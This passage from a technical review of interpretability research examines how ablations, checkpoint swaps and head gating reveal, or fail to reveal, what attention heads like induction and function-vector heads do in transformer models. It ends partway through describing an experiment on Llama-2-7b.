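Even on copying tasks, other components can matter as much as an induction head. Saldaña Ulloa (*Reading Without a Reader*, 2026) zeroed the strongest induction head in each of eight small models and compared the effect on a synthetic copying task with the effects of zeroing 24 random heads. The induction head clearly mattered in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M and less clearly in Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 models, its effect was weak or indistinguishable from that of random heads. Zeroing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

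The comparison is uneven because it sets one of a layer's several heads against the layer's entire MLP. An MLP could also be necessary for copying without helping to match tokens, for example if later layers need its output to process any text. The weak results in GPT-2 may mean that other induction heads did the same job when the strongest was missing. Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction circuits contribute to copying, not that attention matters more than the MLPs.

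The result in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) is harder to reconcile with Yin and Steinhardt's. Sabry and Belz used 19 tasks from the Todd group's collection, which also supplied most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks. They trained some models on ordinary text alone and others on ordinary text mixed with short copying exercises, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. They then ablated either the highest-scoring 2% of induction heads in each layer or an equal number of random heads. The table gives the relative change in few-shot accuracy.

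| Parameters | Ordinary text, induction heads ablated | Ordinary text, random heads ablated | With copying exercises, induction heads ablated | With copying exercises, random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

In the largest model trained on ordinary text, ablating the induction heads did nearly five times as much damage as ablating random heads. This conflicts only partly with Yin and Steinhardt, who found that induction heads matter no more than random ones only in models above 1 billion parameters. None of Sabry and Belz's models is larger than that. Some of their tasks, such as choosing an item from a list, also have the answer in the prompt, and they did not control for FV scores. Their figures are noisy too, since ablating random heads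 in the smallest model improved its accuracy by 17%.

Choosing 2% of heads layer by layer means taking one head from every layer of the largest model, because each of its 30 layers has 24 heads. Only 12 of these 30 heads had a positive induction score, so the ablation probably removed many heads that do no induction. The random control may not match the removed heads in other respects.

In the two smaller models, the first clear induction heads appeared two or three layers closer to the input when training included copying exercises, but ablating the highest-scoring induction heads did less damage than in the models trained on ordinary text alone. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises created redundant induction heads that can replace one another. If so, less damage from ablation would be a sign of more induction in the model.

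### Induction first, function vectors later

Yin and Steinhardt also looked for a connection between the two kinds of head during training. They scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points in a run of 143,000 steps. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000, and their scores then levelled off or declined slightly. FV heads appeared at about step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. A Pythia step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so induction heads formed after roughly 2 billion tokens, close to when Olsson and colleagues saw them form.

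Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, long before the FV heads did, and kept rising throughout training. Induction heads may therefore have caused the early improvement, even if a finished model no longer needs them for these tasks. The only evidence for this is the timing, because Yin and Steinhardt did not report ablations at intermediate points in training.

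Many heads that ended as strong FV heads had been strong induction heads earlier. Their induction scores rose with those of the other induction heads and then fell as their FV scores increased. Yin and Steinhardt found no change in the opposite direction, since the heads that ended as strong induction heads had low FV scores throughout.

They offer two conjectures to explain this. One is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. A model would first learn the simpler induction mechanism, and some heads would then change to a more effective one that builds on it. This fits the order of events, the one-way change in individual heads and the small effect of removing induction heads from finished models. However, some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training, so induction can't be a necessary stage for FV heads.

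The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. On this account, a head still performs induction after its induction score falls. The score measures how much attention the head gives to one position, so it would fall if the head began to divide its attention among several. Olsson and colleagues described a category-matching head that also scored highly for induction, which shows at least that one head can both copy random tokens and respond to more abstract patterns.

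Yin and Steinhardt favour the first conjecture because ablating FV heads without significant induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy. They argue that these purer FV heads should matter less if the important heads were those that combined both mechanisms. But they counted an FV head as pure if its induction score fell outside the top 2%, and FV heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In the seven models where the top FV heads and top induction heads don't overlap, this criterion excludes none of the top FV heads from the ablation. Most heads score low on both measures, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean that a head does much induction, but the experiment doesn't rule out that these heads combine both mechanisms.

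Intervening in training would be a better test than ablating the finished model. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training and measuring whether FV heads still develop. If FV heads developed as usual, induction would not be a necessary stage. If they failed to develop, that would support the first conjecture much more strongly than the order in which the heads develop.

Sabry and Belz did the reverse, using copying exercises to encourage induction. If more induction early in training helped FV heads develop, one might expect the exercises to improve few-shot accuracy. But they made little difference in the two smaller models, and the largest model did better without them. This counts only slightly against the first conjecture, because Sabry and Belz did not measure FV scores and the exercises replaced some ordinary text. They also examined the heads only in finished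 models, so their results do not show whether the exercises made induction heads form earlier.

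## A head that stays the same while its role changes in training

Some heads in the Pythia models score highly for induction early in training and later become function vector heads. The scores don't show whether such a head has changed or whether earlier layers now give it different information. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in a much smaller model in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. The model's second-layer heads served one strategy early in training and another late, but what they did hardly changed. Ablating such a head damages whichever strategy the model is using at the time, so the damage alone can't show what the head does.

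### Two ways to label an image

The model is a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Singh and colleagues trained it on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each with 20 images and a fixed label. Every training prompt contains two images, each followed by its label, and then a third image for the model to label. The third image belongs to the same class as one of the first two.

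The model can find the matching image in the prompt and copy the label beside it. It can also learn during training which label goes with each class, and ignore the other images. Both strategies give the same answer on every training prompt, so Singh and colleagues built test prompts where the two strategies give different answers. In this invented example, training has paired class X with label 24, Y with 25 and Z with 31, and the model has to label an image of class X.

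| Test | Prompt | Answer from pairings in the prompt | Answer from stored pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training prompt | X 24, Y 25, X | 24 | 24 |
| New labels | X 0, Y 1, X | 0 | a guess |
| Right label, no matching image | Y 24, Z 31, X | a guess | 24 |
| Swapped labels | X 25, Y 24, X | 25 | 24 |
| Neither label nor matching image | Y 25, Z 31, X | a guess | 24, if the model can recall it unaided |

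The model never learned the last test. Even after a run 16 times as long as the main one, its accuracy was only 0.08%, while guessing among all 12,800 labels would score 0.008%. Its stored pairings only help it choose between labels already in the prompt, which Singh and colleagues call "context-constrained in-weights learning". On the other tests they compare only the two labels in the prompt, so guessing scores 50%.

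The model first learns to use the pairings in the prompt. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it can also use pairings stored during training, and its answers to the swapped-label prompts shift from the label in the prompt to the label from training. By the end of training, it relies on the stored pairings and scores 98.7% when the prompt contains the right label but no matching image.

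### Swapping layers between checkpoints

The early strategy uses an induction circuit. At each label, first-layer heads attend to the previous token, which is the image, and record what it shows. At the final image, second-layer heads attend to the label whose recorded image matches, and copy that label to the output.

In the late strategy, the first-layer heads at a label attend to the label itself. The second-layer heads attend to and copy the label that training paired with the final image's class, regardless of which image it now follows. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer now turns each label into something like a typical image of its class. If so, the second-layer heads in both strategies compare the final image with the image information at each label. The researchers say this is hard to verify directly.

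Their main evidence comes from swapping weights between checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They replaced each checkpoint's second layer and unembedding matrix with those from the end of training. Except at the very start of training, these hybrids performed much like the original checkpoints on all the tests. So a first layer from the peak of the early strategy still produces that strategy, even with a second layer from a model that no longer uses it.

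They also did the reverse, putting the embedding and first layer from one checkpoint into every later one. Performance stayed roughly at the chosen checkpoint's level, even though the second layer came from progressively later checkpoints. The switch between strategies must therefore come from changes in the embedding and first layer.

Checkpoint swaps have an advantage over ablations here, because an ablation can do damage for many reasons, including an unnatural replacement value, while two halves from different checkpoints are unlikely to work together by accident. But the swaps move the embedding along with the first layer, so only the attention patterns connect the change to the first-layer heads in particular. The swaps also show only that the second layer's function stayed the same on these tests, and its weights may still have drifted in ways the tests don't detect.

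Singh and colleagues also trained new models on prompts whose pairings changed every time, so that only the early strategy could work. An ordinary model learned very slowly, but one with its second layer fixed at the weights from the end of the main run learned quickly. To check whether those weights helped only because the main run had once used the early strategy, the researchers repeated the test with second layers from a run in which only the late strategy could work. Weights from between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into that run made the early strategy learnable, while earlier and later ones did not. Second-layer heads trained only for the late strategy can therefore support the early one for a while, but eventually become too specialised.

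### Cutting one path at a time

The first-layer heads can affect the answer directly, or by changing the queries, keys or values of the second layer. An ordinary ablation removes all of these effects. Pattern-preserving ablation, which Olsson and colleagues used on small language models, separates some of them by removing the first layer's output while reusing the second layer's attention patterns from an intact run. Any drop in performance then comes from changes to the second layer's values or from the loss of the direct path.

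Singh and colleagues extended this to queries, keys and values. They removed the output of every first-layer head from the fully trained model and chose which second-layer quantities to restore from the intact run. The test prompts contained the right label but no matching image.

| Restored in the second layer | Paths that lose the first layer's output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (intact model) | None | 98.7% |
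| Queries, keys and values | Direct path to the output | 98.5% |
| Queries and keys | Direct path and values | 59.3% |
| Queries and values | Direct path and keys | 57.5% |
| Keys and values | Direct path and queries | 95.4% |

The 98.5% result shows that, for this strategy, the model needs almost nothing that the first-layer heads write directly to the output. They affect the answer through the second layer. In the 59.3% case, the second-layer heads still attend to the right label, but the values they copy from it are no longer good enough to produce the answer. In the 57.5% case, the values are intact, but the heads don't attend to the right label. The 95.4% result shows that the queries hardly depend on the first layer, which makes sense because the query comes from the final image and the second layer can read that image directly.

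The same model without any attention heads is a better baseline than the 50% expected from guessing. It still picks the right label 62.5% of the time, because the embedding and unembedding matrices store a little information about the pairings. Both 59.3% and 57.5% are below this, so removing the first layer's contribution from either the keys or the values of the second-layer heads leaves the model slightly less accurate than it would be with no heads at all. The two losses can't be added together, because the heads need both contributions and removing either one already eliminates their whole benefit.

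We can't tell from these numbers what the first layer puts into the keys and values. Some of the damage may also come from the values that replaced the removed outputs. An earlier paper by the same group, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), includes sample code that sets the removed outputs to zero. If the later experiments did the same, they also removed any constant part of those outputs that the second layer had come to rely on.

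The late strategy does not need two layers, since a one-layer model learned it just as well from the same training prompts. The ablations show only that the two-layer model depends on its first layer. It probably does so because its second layer also had to work with the early strategy.

In the 2024 paper, Singh and colleagues used similar ablations on a model trained only to use the pairings in the prompt. Three of its first-layer heads attended to the previous token. Removing these three left accuracy at 99.85% with the second layer's attention patterns intact, but at 69.87% with only its values intact. Removing the other five left accuracy at 34.27% with the patterns intact and 99.32% with only the values intact. The three heads therefore mainly affect where the second layer attends, and the other five affect what it copies. Removing all eight heads with the patterns intact left accuracy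 at about 55%, which is higher than when only the five were removed.

### The same damage under two strategies

Suppose a researcher ablates the second-layer heads when the early strategy peaks, and again at the end of training. Both strategies depend on these heads, so the model should fail both times. The two failures would look alike on ordinary training prompts, where the strategies agree. From the special test prompts, the researcher would conclude that the heads perform induction at the first checkpoint and retrieve stored labels at the second. The researcher would be right each time about which strategy the ablation disrupted, but at both checkpoints the heads themselves only find the label that best fits the final image and copy it.

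Singh and colleagues tested the copying part directly. In the fully trained model, they left one second-layer head active at a time and set by hand how it divided its attention between the two labels. For every head, the more attention they gave the correct label, the more often the model predicted it. These heads therefore copy the label they attend to, whatever determines their attention.

Attention scores can mislead in the same way as ablations. On the swapped-label prompts, the second-layer heads at first attend more to the label beside the matching image and later attend more to the other label. A score based on this difference rises and then reverses, although how the heads respond to their inputs has barely changed. The falling induction scores of some Pythia heads are therefore only weak evidence that those heads themselves changed.

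At checkpoints near the peak of the early strategy, ablating first-layer heads 1, 4 and 7, which attend to the previous token, reduced accuracy on new labels to chance. Singh and colleagues then retrained the model from the same starting weights with these three heads switched off throughout. The early strategy still appeared, only slightly later, so other heads must have learned to do what these three did. Ablating a head after training can show that it is necessary in the finished model, but the model could have learned the same strategy without it.

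When they instead prevented every first-layer head from attending to the previous token during training, the early strategy never appeared. The late strategy still developed much as usual, so it doesn't need the early one to develop first.

### Heads that do better alone and worse together

In the 2024 model, the second-layer heads' contributions seemed to be additive. Ablating any one of them barely lowered accuracy, and removing the strongest lowered it by only about 1 percentage point. The model scored about 98% with only that head left in the layer, and about the same with only the other seven. Singh and colleagues took this redundancy as a warning against relying on single-head ablations.

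On average, the second-layer heads of the 2025 model all attend to the same label, but their attention can differ a lot on individual prompts. No head gives the correct label its full attention, and their average attention to it levels off at around 0.8. Singh and colleagues sharpened one head's attention, so that it gave more weight to whichever label it already attended to most. This improved accuracy when that head was the only active one in its layer, but often made the model worse when all eight were active.

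The researchers suggest that the heads store the 12,800 pairings in superposition, meaning that each pairing is spread over several heads and each head helps store many pairings. Eight heads with eight dimensions each have far too little room to store each pairing separately. The researchers call this idea speculative.

The result doesn't require the heads to affect one another, which heads in the same layer can't do. Suppose three heads push towards the right label by −1, 0.8 and 0.7. The total is 0.5, so the model answers correctly. If sharpening doubles the first head's push to −2, the total becomes −0.5 and the answer is wrong, although the pushes still just add up. On prompts where that head pushes towards the right label but too weakly, sharpening would improve its own performance. Because the heads' errors partly cancel, a head's performance alone is a poor guide to what it adds to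 the group.

### From the toy model to language models

The toy model shows that a head can keep its function while its role changes, but not how often this happens in language models. Singh and colleagues saw the same shift between strategies when they changed the starting weights and when they added MLPs. However, the early strategy did not emerge in a two-layer model that used either of two other common ways of encoding token positions. It also did not emerge with only 1,600 classes and five images per class.

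They checked one prediction in a 12-layer model with MLPs. The late strategy has an advantage because it doesn't have to match two different images of the same character. When the prompt contained the exact image the model had to label, the early strategy persisted in both the small model and the larger one. This supports their explanation of why the early strategy normally fades, but it tests the larger model's behaviour and doesn't show that the larger model's heads are shared.

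Which layer the two strategies share also depends on the task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer models on sequences from a fixed set of random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When the set contains roughly 94 to 7,000 processes, a model first learns to use an induction head to estimate the probabilities of moving between states from the sequence. Later it learns to recognise which of the memorised processes produced the sequence. The first layer attends to the previous state under both strategies. The second layer switches from attending to what followed earlier occurrences of the current state to averaging over the whole sequence.

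Gibson and colleagues tested what the second layer does after the change by moving its attention output from a sequence produced by one process into a sequence produced by another. The model then made predictions that fit the first process. The output therefore carries information about which process produced the sequence, and the rest of the model uses it to make predictions.

In language models, the best-documented pattern is the reverse of the one in the toy model. The role stays the same while the heads filling it change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the name task through the training of several Pythia models. In Pythia-160M, head L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, L5H9 lost its ability on another task, continuing sequences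 such as days of the week, just as L11H0 got better at it. The model's performance and the general steps of the name circuit stayed stable. Ablating L4H6 would thus give different results at different checkpoints, even though the model solves the name task in much the same way.

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, also found frequent changes of role while tracing how OLMo-7B recalls facts. They looked at heads that contribute only to particular answers, and compared the final model with the last of 40 earlier snapshots. Only 20% of the heads that had this role in either version had it in both. That snapshot was taken less than a third of the way through training, though, so the heads had a long time to change. The researchers also measured contributions without ablation and assigned roles using a fixed threshold, so a small change in a head's contribution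 could count as a new role.

One experiment gives direct but modest evidence that a language-model head's apparent type depends on its inputs. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) took the output of an early layer, which contained previous-token heads, from a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and inserted it into the untrained version of that model. The highest induction score among the later heads, whose weights were still random, rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The strongest induction heads score above 0.8 after training, so most of an induction head's behaviour must still come from its own weights.

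Şahin and colleagues also trained a model without penalising its errors on tokens that induction could predict. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 0.8 for induction, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. Function vector heads still developed, and average accuracy on 34 tasks that require more than copying was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. This is evidence against the conjecture that function vector heads must develop from strong induction heads, although the training weakened induction but did not eliminate it.

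## Llama 3 heads whose importance depends on which other heads remain

A model may need a head only when certain other heads are missing, as GPT-2 small needs its backup name movers. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same dependence across four Llama 3 models. They searched ten times for the heads that each task needs. Most heads came up in at least one search, but on some tasks hardly any came up in all ten. This may help explain the older finding that researchers can often remove a large share of a transformer's heads with little loss of performance.

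### Pruning experiments from 2019

Pruning means removing parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) pruned heads from two models by zeroing them. One model translated English into French and had 16 heads in each attention layer. The other was BERT, a Google language model with 144 heads, which they had trained further to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

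"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first tested a translation model by zeroing one head at a time. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence, only eight changed the BLEU score significantly when removed, and removing four of those eight improved it. The paper then zeroed all the heads in a layer except one. The best single head was enough in most layers, but in the last layer that connects the translation to the English sentence, the score fell by 13.56 points. When heads were removed from all layers together, starting with those that seemed least important, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without a noticeable drop in performance. Removing more made performance fall sharply.

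Removing most of the 88 heads together lowered the score, even though removing any one of them made no difference in the single-head test. When Michel and colleagues kept only 20% of the 96 heads, the score fell by about six points, to around 30. They describe a head whose removal makes no difference as "redundant given the rest of the model", and the rest of the model changes whenever another head is removed.

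Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed many more heads by letting the model adapt. They studied the 48 heads that process the English sentence in an English–Russian translation model. They gave each head a gate, a number that multiplies its output, and continued training with a penalty for open gates. The model lost only 0.15 BLEU with 38 of the 48 heads removed. A model for film subtitles lost 0.25 BLEU with 44 removed.

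As the number of heads fell, some of the remaining heads that had attended to the neighbouring word also began to track grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. The small loss shows that ten heads can learn to perform nearly as well as all 48, but not that the other 38 contributed nothing before they were removed. Similarly, *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) reports that even deliberately "bad" subsets of BERT's components, once retrained, did about as well as some older language systems.

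### One gate per head, fitted twice

Nam and colleagues also use gates, but they freeze the model's weights, so the remaining heads cannot learn new functions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give every head a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, with the same value for all prompts.
2. Adjust the gates by gradient descent to make the right answers as probable as possible.
3. Continue from these gates with a slight pressure towards 1, which favours keeping heads. Call the result G⁺.
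4. Return to the gates from step 2 and continue with a slight pressure towards 0, which favours removing heads. Call the result G⁻.

All the fits minimise the same quantity:

loss = −Σ log P(answer | prompt, G) − λ · Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The first sum runs over the prompts and the second over the heads. The function σ⁻¹ grows as a gate opens, and Nam and colleagues limit its range so that the task matters more than the pressure. The setting λ is zero in step 2, positive in step 3 and negative in step 4.

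An open gate is ambiguous without this pressure. It may be open because the task needs the head, or because closing it would make no difference. Fitting the gates twice separates these cases, as three invented heads show:

| G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation: G⁻ | Interference: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevance: G⁺ · (1 − G⁻) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Facilitating |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Interfering |
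| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Irrelevant |

Closing a head's gate completely zero-ablates the head. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open even when pushed to close, interfering if its gate stays closed even when pushed to open, and irrelevant if its gate moves whichever way it is pushed.

### Ten runs on each task

Nam and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned version of the 3B model, and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were questions about syntax, common-sense questions and mathematics problems with worked solutions. They fitted the gates ten times for each model and task, with a different random seed each time, and counted a label when its score reached 0.5.

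On average, 25.6% of heads were facilitating for syntax, 27.4% for common sense and 52.6% for mathematics. Most of the others were irrelevant. These shares hardly differed between the four models, but the heads that made them up changed from run to run. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run. The table gives the share of heads that were facilitating in all ten runs, followed by the share that were facilitating in at least one.

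| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.2% / 72.1% | 1.5% / 67.9% | 0.7% / 72.8% | 1.4% / 68.5% |
| Common sense | 3.9% / 56.6% | 4.5% / 75.4% | 3.0% / 68.2% | 18.7% / 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 38.3% / 81.1% | 24.6% / 75.1% | 18.3% / 74.4% | 25.3% / 75.0% |

Of the heads labeled facilitating in a typical run, only about one in twenty had that label in every run for syntax, compared with about half for mathematics. On each task, at most 1.3% of heads were labeled interfering in every run.

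More runs would widen the gap between the two figures in each cell, so it helps to compare them with chance. If each syntax run had picked 25.6% of the heads at random, about 95% of heads would have been picked at least once and almost none every time. The actual figures are around 70% and 1%. The runs therefore overlap more than chance would predict, mostly in the heads they leave out.

Redundancy would produce this pattern. If two heads form an OR gate, either one is enough for the task. The fit that favours keeping heads leaves both open, while the fit that favours removing them closes one, and a small difference between runs can decide which. The head that stays open then counts as facilitating and the other as irrelevant. Over ten runs, each head will probably count as facilitating in some runs but not all, although the task always needs one of them.

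Nam and colleagues favour the interpretation that several different subsets of heads are each sufficient for the task. If so, a head's label describes its relation to one subset. "Irrelevant" means the model can do without the head as long as the heads in that subset remain.

Some heads switch between helping and harming. On syntax, 72.8% of the heads in the 3B Instruct model were labeled facilitating in at least one run, and 56.1% were labeled interfering in at least one. These shares add up to 128.9%, so at least 28.9% of the heads had both labels. A head that corrects another head's error could behave this way, because its correction becomes an error once the other head is gone. Kadem and Zheng point out that an influential set of criteria for explanations assumes that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. If the labels are right, that assumption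 fails for many of these heads.

### Whether the fitting explains the variation

The model and the task are the same in all ten runs, so the fitting must at least trigger the differences between them. A sceptic would say that the fitting also fully explains these differences, because the search stops at arbitrary gate values, and that the labels are therefore mostly noise.

Nam and colleagues have some evidence against this. Starting from the gates in G⁺, they switched off up to 50 heads in order of each score. Removing facilitating heads made the right answers less probable, removing irrelevant heads changed little, and removing interfering heads made the right answers more probable until no interfering heads were left. The labels therefore predict the effects of removing heads in this setting. But the test starts from the fitted gates, so it doesn't show what the same heads do in the intact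 model.

They also compared the gates with another method, which finds heads by moving their outputs between prompts. In the 3B Instruct model, function vector heads and heads that process abstract patterns such as ABA had much higher facilitation scores than other heads. The comparison used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 runs. This makes sense if several different subsets of heads are each sufficient, but it also makes high scores easy to reach, since around 70% of this model's heads reach 0.5 at least once on each of the three main tasks.

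The mathematics results are also hard to explain if the method always produces unstable labels. Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics needs more heads because it involves many steps. Another possible explanation is that worked solutions are long and the first term of the loss covers the whole answer, so the same pressure on the gates may be weaker relative to the task. More heads would then stay open in every run even if mathematics had just as many alternative subsets of heads.

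The most direct evidence would be that each run's subset does the task well on new prompts. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) later used the method to fit gates on questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly and with high confidence, then removed every head that was not facilitating. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 60% to 24%, roughly what guessing among four answers would give. A random mask of the same size gave a similar 21%. The paper typically used fewer than 50 examples and defined interfering and irrelevant heads differently, so this does not refute the earlier results. But it shows that the heads a fit labels as facilitating may not be sufficient for the wider task.

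Work on GPT-2 gives stronger evidence that alternatives exist. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for sets of connections that could do the name task with all other connections zeroed, and penalized reusing connections from an earlier set. Two of the sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total. Both preferred the correct name on every prompt, although they shared only 96 connections, about twice the overlap expected from random selection.

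Chen and colleagues argue that these are coexisting mechanisms, not backups that ablation activates, but their own figures complicate this. Removing set A from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, slightly below chance, even though all but 96 of B's connections remained. So B can do the task in isolation but does not compensate for the loss of A in the full model. They also found a set of only three connections that does the task. The test requires only a preference for one of two names, and the search optimises for passing it, so some of these sets may use a method that the intact model never uses.

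Different subsets can also implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying tokens from earlier in the prompt. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits had different connections, but those extracted using rare tokens generally worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many interchangeable circuits, because redundancy makes many connections individually dispensable.

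On that account, both readings of the Llama results are partly right, because the model has redundant heads and chance in the fitting determines which subset is selected. It would be useful to test whether the heads that most runs label as facilitating are enough to do the task alone. On syntax they might not be, because so few heads are facilitating in every run.

The method affects how much of the variation can be avoided. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew several samples from the same dataset and found that an improved way of estimating importance gave more consistent circuits, which matched the model about as well as those from the older method. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) learned masks for Llama 3.2 1B on the name task and got highly consistent results from five random seeds. Learned masks can therefore be stable in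 a Llama model, at least on a narrow task. Other subsets may still be sufficient, because a search could consistently select the same one of two interchangeable heads.

### Instructions and examples

The ordinary gates cannot separate the parts of a task. To give antonyms after seeing ten examples, a model has to work out what the task is and then find the right word, and heads for both steps will be facilitating. Nam and colleagues therefore added a contrastive version, which fits one set of gates to preserve performance on one kind of prompt and destroy it on another:

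contrastive loss = loss on prompts to retain − loss on prompts to forget

They tested this on the 3B Instruct model with six simple tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and plurals. Each task came in two formats, one with ten examples and one with a written instruction and a single example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. For plurals, the results were:

| What the gates should suppress | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with an instruction |
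|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 98% | 98% |
| Following instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Learning from examples | 0% | 21% |

Performance on the suppressed format collapsed on the other tasks too. Performance on the retained format held up well on four of the six tasks when that format used examples, and on three when it used instructions. The gates were fitted on five tasks and tested on the remaining one, so they must affect something that the tasks share. This supports the claim that following instructions and learning from examples rely on partly separate heads. The failures on the retained format suggest that some heads either serve both or help carry out the task once the model has recognised it.

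The zeros are less informative than they appear because the contrastive loss rewards any failure on the suppressed prompts. The gates may disrupt how the model reads a list of ten examples without removing its ability to infer a task from them. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that even this version reveals little about what the heads compute. If several subsets of heads can support each ability, removing heads other than those switched off in one contrastive fit might also separate the two abilities.

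## Whether the damage is specific to one task

Ablating a head may harm a task such as translation even if the head serves every task, so researchers also measure the effect on other tasks and the effect of ablating other heads. Such comparisons support the claim that Llama 2 has two kinds of induction head for two kinds of copying. But when researchers extracted circuits for six tasks from several small models, removing one task's heads and MLPs usually harmed the other tasks about as much as that one.

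### What a double dissociation adds

Testing a few more tasks isn't always enough to show that damage is specific to one of them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip that ran the Apple I. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 made no difference. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, so a researcher might mistakenly conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

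Engineers know what every part of this chip does, and no transistor serves a particular game. The transistors make up simple circuits such as adders, and a game can still run without a transistor it doesn't need. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the removals if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Language tasks also combine several operations. To translate a word, a model must also read the prompt, work out the task and find the right word in the list.

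Tasks also differ in how easily damage disrupts them. If task 1 is harder than task 2, almost any ablation might lower accuracy on task 1 first. Neuropsychologists deal with this by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while damage B does the reverse. The standard example, which *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes, is that damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. With invented numbers for a model, the pattern would be:

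| Heads removed | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Set A | 40% | 85% |
| Set B | 84% | 45% |
| Random set of the same size | 86% | 86% |

Removing set B hurts task 2 far more than task 1, so the large drop on task 1 after removing set A can't be explained by task 1 being fragile. Removing the same number of heads at random lowers performance on either task by only about four points, so the two large drops must depend on which heads are missing.

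A double dissociation doesn't prove that the model has two separate mechanisms. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, point out that a single process can produce the same pattern. Suppose one number in a model controls how literally it copies. The number is normally 0.5, verbatim copying fails below 0.4, and translation fails above 0.6. If removing set A lowers the number to 0.3 and removing set B raises it to 0.7, the first removal breaks only verbatim copying and the second breaks only translation, although both sets only adjust the same number and neither carries any words.

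*Systemic neuropsychology* adds that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks without separable components. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that each case should be judged on its merits and in light of other evidence.

### Copying tokens and copying words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) report a double dissociation between token induction heads and concept induction heads. Token induction heads are the ordinary kind, which copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy a whole word as a unit. A model that splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing" could copy the word either way. Feucht and colleagues looked for both kinds of head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

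To find them, they wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens leads up to a name or phrase and then appears again. They took one head's output at the end of the repeated string and inserted it into a prompt whose first half was different, so that there was nothing to copy. They then measured

concept score = average rise in P(second token of the name or phrase)

If a head makes "ax" more probable before the model has reached "w", it probably carries the whole word. The token score used random tokens in place of the name and measured the rise in the probability of the next token. The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. The attention patterns, which were not used to compute the scores, also differed. The top token heads mostly attended to the next token to be copied, and the top concept heads to the last token of the next word.

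For the ablations, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a matching list that lacked its last item. The second list might contain English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. One version used strings of random tokens, which a model can only copy verbatim. They mean-ablated the top-ranked heads of each kind at every position, using averages over 1,024 unrelated documents, and increased the number of heads step by step. The pattern in Llama-2-7b was:

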